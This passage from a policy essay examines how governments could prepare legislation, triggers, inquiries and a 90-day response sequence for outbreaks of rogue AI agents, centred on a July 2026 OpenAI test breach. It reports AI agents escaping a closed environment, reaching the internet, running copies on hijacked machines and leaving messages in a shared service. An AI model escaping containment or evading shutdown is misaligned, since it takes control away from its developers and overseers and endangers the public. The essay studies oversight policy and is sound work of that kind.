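The five conditions help explain whether governments reach any agreement, which is different from whether that agreement addresses the cause. The two Chernobyl conventions oblige countries to warn their neighbours and help one another after an accident. They didn't make any reactor safer, and a convention on plant safety followed only in 1994. The Montreal Protocol addressed the cause by phasing out ozone-depleting gases, and it built on more than a decade of work.

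Four famous cases, judged in hindsight, are weak evidence for a general rule. Domestic laws may also need fewer of the conditions, since Three Mile Island changed American regulation without harming any other country. But the contrast between Chernobyl and the ozone layer is a good reason to examine which measures governments prepare, as well as whether they prepare any.

### The parts of preparation

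Legal text is the most obvious thing to prepare. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments negotiate in calm conditions and adopt when a crisis makes it possible. Its example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down another group of gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments agreed on it.

A legal text drafted before a crisis needs a fixed core of obligations and definitions, parts that governments can adopt separately to suit the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce it. For rogue agents, the parts could follow the chain of causes, covering internal tests, the publication of weights, and agents' permissions. Legislators could then have taken up the part on internal tests in July without reopening the argument about the others. Drafting early helps root-cause measures most because they take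 the longest to write.

Triggers agreed in advance determine which events start which response, and how early in the chain that response begins. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so they apply near the sixth link. If the trigger had been an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment, the response would have begun at the third link, on 26 May. A trigger that low is practical only if it starts a modest response, such as an inquiry.

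Standing authority lets officials act without stretching a law meant for something else. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop Anthropic's models. Chatham House wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions, including powers to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. To address the root cause, such powers must let officials obtain training records and keep a model off until its developer has corrected the problem.

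Incident reporting and independent investigation provide evidence of where an outbreak came from. After Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission whose report led to reforms in operator training and emergency planning. METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI allowed it, but a permanent investigating body wouldn't have needed permission.

Employees are another source of evidence. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential reporting channel open to developers and the public, but its sponsors left the whistleblower protections out of their June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could therefore lose their job for reporting a danger. A separate whistleblower bill went to a House committee in May 2025 and hasn't advanced since, according to Broadband Breakfast.

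Attribution capacity is the people, shared data and agreed methods needed to work out whose agents are responsible. Without it, governments can agree only on responses that make sense whoever is responsible, and in RAND's exercise those were all symptom-level. The long dispute over COVID-19's origin shows how an unknown cause can divide countries that need to cooperate. Chatham House suggests joint investigations by allied governments and rapid-response teams based in the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. These institutes already work with AI laboratories and with one another.

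Building coalitions before the crisis helps prepare the politics stream. Coalitions matter most for measures with powerful opponents, such as limits on large developers. DuPont's change of side suggests looking for companies that would gain from a rule. A developer that already pays for rigorous audits might welcome a law that requires its rivals to do the same, though it will probably press for a standard it already meets.

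In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts to assess the causes and inform Congress's response. This role is promising, but a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over its logs.

The public will also need an explanation of the event, and the first plausible one often sticks. People will expect a remedy aimed at one company if they hear that its carelessness was to blame, but a general rule will make more sense to them if they hear that the cause was a training method several companies share. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, linked the July breakout to the bill's reporting duties on the day her colleagues introduced it (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER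 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The wider explanation needs supporting evidence, and in July the evidence supported it only partly. Other laboratories disclosed break-ins of their own, but some of the causes, such as the disabled safeguards, were specific to OpenAI's test. An honest early account would have included both facts and left open how far the problem extended beyond OpenAI.

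Rehearsals show which of these parts is missing. RAND's players found that the government had no good list of the machines they wanted to switch off. Chatham House reports that its exercises have pushed participants to consider what their choices mean for governance more broadly. An exercise that ends once the agents are contained will mostly improve containment. To favour root-cause measures, an exercise should continue until the agents are gone, public attention is fading, and the players have to decide whether the developer may restart.

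### Plans that stop at containment

Much planning for loss of control is about the first days of an incident. Vermeer's RAND study of three extreme options deals only with containing or destroying a rogue system, and includes nothing that would prevent a second one.

Gruetzemacher's plan goes further, because rebuilt infrastructure would make the next incident milder. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend limits on permissions that apply before any incident, so these limits don't depend on a crisis.

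Chatham House pays the most attention to the aftermath. It regards circuit breakers and kill switches partly as ways to give governments time for longer-term measures. But its ready-made agreements are templates, which a government could fill entirely with containment measures. Most of these plans lack a deadline for deciding what to do about the cause.

### The two bills of July 2026

Two bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, originated before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published in June. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, but that timing doesn't mean they improvised it in response.

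The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is stamped 2 June. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act's draft of 13 July also came before the disclosures, though its headline wrongly puts the bill's introduction before the breach itself.

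The Kill Switch Act was probably preparation for a different problem. The Office of Rep. Lieu presents it as a response to the July breach and the June order against Anthropic, and says it targets a "deployed" model that goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails. The June case fits that description much better than the July breach, because Anthropic's customers were using the models and the government had no suitable law.

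Other sponsors also had proposals ready. Moran had published an incident-reporting bill by 30 June, according to Capitol Releases. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced his bill on testing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated text | 2 June, within a wider draft | 13 July |
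| Public draft before introduction | Yes | None known |
| Scope | Reports, audits and emergency orders, including for training and internal use | Ability to stop a system, incident reports and shutdown orders |
| Fit to the July breach | Fair, through a report in May | Poor, because it excludes structured tests |
| Progress by early December | In committee, and Trahan is rewriting it | In committee, and Lieu wants it passed before January |

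The clearer difference is that outsiders could criticise the FRONTIER Act before its sponsors introduced it. The June draft based its thresholds only on revenue, so a rich laboratory that sold nothing would have had no duties. A critic pointed this out, and the Act now imposes its basic duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, as *Congress moves at tech pace* reports. The Kill Switch Act still has the same gap. An AI auditing institute also said that the FRONTIER Act incorporated much of the feedback on the draft, according to Capitol Releases.

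Neither bill passed, despite the preparation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Trahan published an outline of her revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Kill Switch Act's prospects may have improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

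A narrow bill isn't necessarily easier to pass, either. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give humans a way to shut down their systems. It was one of several failed attempts to set federal standards (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Comparing two bills can't show how much preparation matters, because the bills also differ in scope and sponsors. The comparison does suggest that publishing a draft early improves the text, but that even a well-written bill can't pass until it has enough political support.

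### A 90-day sequence

A legislature could also decide in advance what happens after an outbreak, and in what order. The illustrative sequence below combines emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act with an automatic inquiry and a scheduled vote. The last column gives the dates if the sequence had started with OpenAI's disclosure.

| Day | What happens | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government orders the developer to stop the agents and preserve weights and logs | 21 July |
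| 3 | Independent investigators get access to the developer's records and staff | 24 July |
| 14 | They publish a first finding on which model was involved and how it got out | 4 August |
| 45 | They report on the causes, and the order expires unless the government renews it | 4 September |
| 60 | An agency matches the findings to measures that legislators have already drafted | 19 September |
| 90 | Legislators vote on those measures, and any renewed order expires | 19 October |

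The expiry dates stop a temporary emergency power from becoming permanent. They also prevent containment from replacing a decision about the cause, because everyone knows the model can come back on a set date. Orders to remove copies from hijacked machines should not expire, since nobody benefits if those copies resume running.

To renew an order under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk again, and bears the burden of justifying the order if the developer asks for a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In this sequence, the government would also have to show that the developer hadn't corrected the cause the investigators found. If they hadn't found one by day 45, the government could renew the order once, up to day 90, so that the developer couldn't wait out the inquiry.

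The timetable for the inquiry is realistic. METR published its report on 26 August, which would have been day 36, after only six days on OpenAI's premises. An inquiry into anonymous copies of an open model might take much longer, and investigators would then have to report on day 45 that the source was unknown. Legislators could still vote on measures that don't depend on knowing the source, such as checks before developers publish weights.

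The vote is the weakest step. Day 90 would have fallen 15 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress are usually at home campaigning. Congress also has a poor record with deadlines it sets for itself. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but they have mostly ignored this requirement. A rule that let any member force the vote would be harder to ignore, though each chamber can change its own rules.

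Congress could instead let a root-cause measure take effect by default. Its 1990 law on closing military bases let a commission's list take effect unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. Under a similar law for AI outbreaks, a regulator's temporary limit on the kind of training or testing that caused the outbreak would start on day 90 unless Congress voted it down. This would favour root-cause measures much more strongly, and would be that much harder to enact.

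An earlier trigger would have helped more than a faster timetable. If OpenAI had been required to report the agent that reached the internet on 26 May, and the timetable had started with that report, the company's hacking tests of 8 July would have fallen on day 43. By then, investigators would have been almost finished and might well have learned about the messages in the shared service.

### What speaks against relying on a crisis

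All of this assumes that an outbreak gives people a warning they can use, which it may not. The first severe outbreak could be too large to recover from, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, or a developer could hide the smaller ones. The July breach did provide a warning, but the next one may do more harm. This is a good reason not to wait for a crisis, but preparing is still useful because legislators can pass a prepared bill without one. Illinois, for example, adopted its audit law before the July breach.

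A long series of small incidents may also make rogue agents seem normal. By autumn 2026, three laboratories had disclosed such incidents. Giella reports that Bill Gates argued against the focus on kill switches because agents did not yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He preferred compulsory monitoring. As far as anyone knows, he is right about agents outside laboratories, but setting the threshold there makes lesser incidents look tolerable.

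Fixed triggers are a partial solution because they work even after the shock has faded. A law could require an inquiry after one serious incident or three minor ones within a year. How officials present the record of incidents also matters. People find a gradual change more alarming when they see it as a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than as a slowly rising temperature curve. A yearly table of which laboratories lost control of an agent might have the same effect. Neither measure guarantees that politicians will act on an inquiry's results.

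False alarms are a more immediate danger. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of each other, when many people were already worried about rogue agents. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country. Anyone who had confidently blamed AI agents would have been less believable the next time they warned about them.

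Some false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose rogue agents cause two of the 200 large outages in a year. A detection method that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 12 alarms, of which about ten are false. These numbers are invented, but false alarms generally outnumber real ones when the event is rare. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, and a shutdown should require firmer evidence. With that precaution, the objection mostly fails, because an inquiry that finds nothing does little harm and can reassure the public.

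People with prepared agendas can also exploit fear, as Birkland's example of the Patriot Act suggests. The Kill Switch Act is a much milder case. Its sponsors presented it as an answer to a breach, but its exemption for tests might have excluded that breach, and a frightened public can't be expected to notice such a clause.

The best protection is to publish drafts early, so that opponents can read them before anyone is frightened, and to put to a vote only the parts that match an independent finding. If advocates keep their text private until the crisis, the objection fully applies to them. Even with open drafts, someone still chooses which measures to offer, and developers have more lawyers than their critics.

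Finally, laws written in haste can contain mistakes that are hard to undo. Even the FRONTIER Act, which had seven weeks between its first dated draft and its final text, shows signs of hurry. Its definitions are numbered, but other sections cite them by letter, so those references in the U.S. House of Representatives text don't match any definition. Congress could easily correct that, but it would find it harder to restore state laws after a weaker federal law had replaced them, or to lower a computing threshold that the bill allows officials only to raise.

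Expiry dates and compulsory reviews answer part of this objection, but they also apply to good laws. If a limit on training lapsed after two years, developers could plan for its end. Short expiry dates make more sense for emergency powers, and required reviews make more sense for permanent rules. The objection remains strong against any clause that stops others from acting. The auditing institute that praised the FRONTIER Act asked for a change to one such clause so that states would keep their own laws until the federal replacements are ready.
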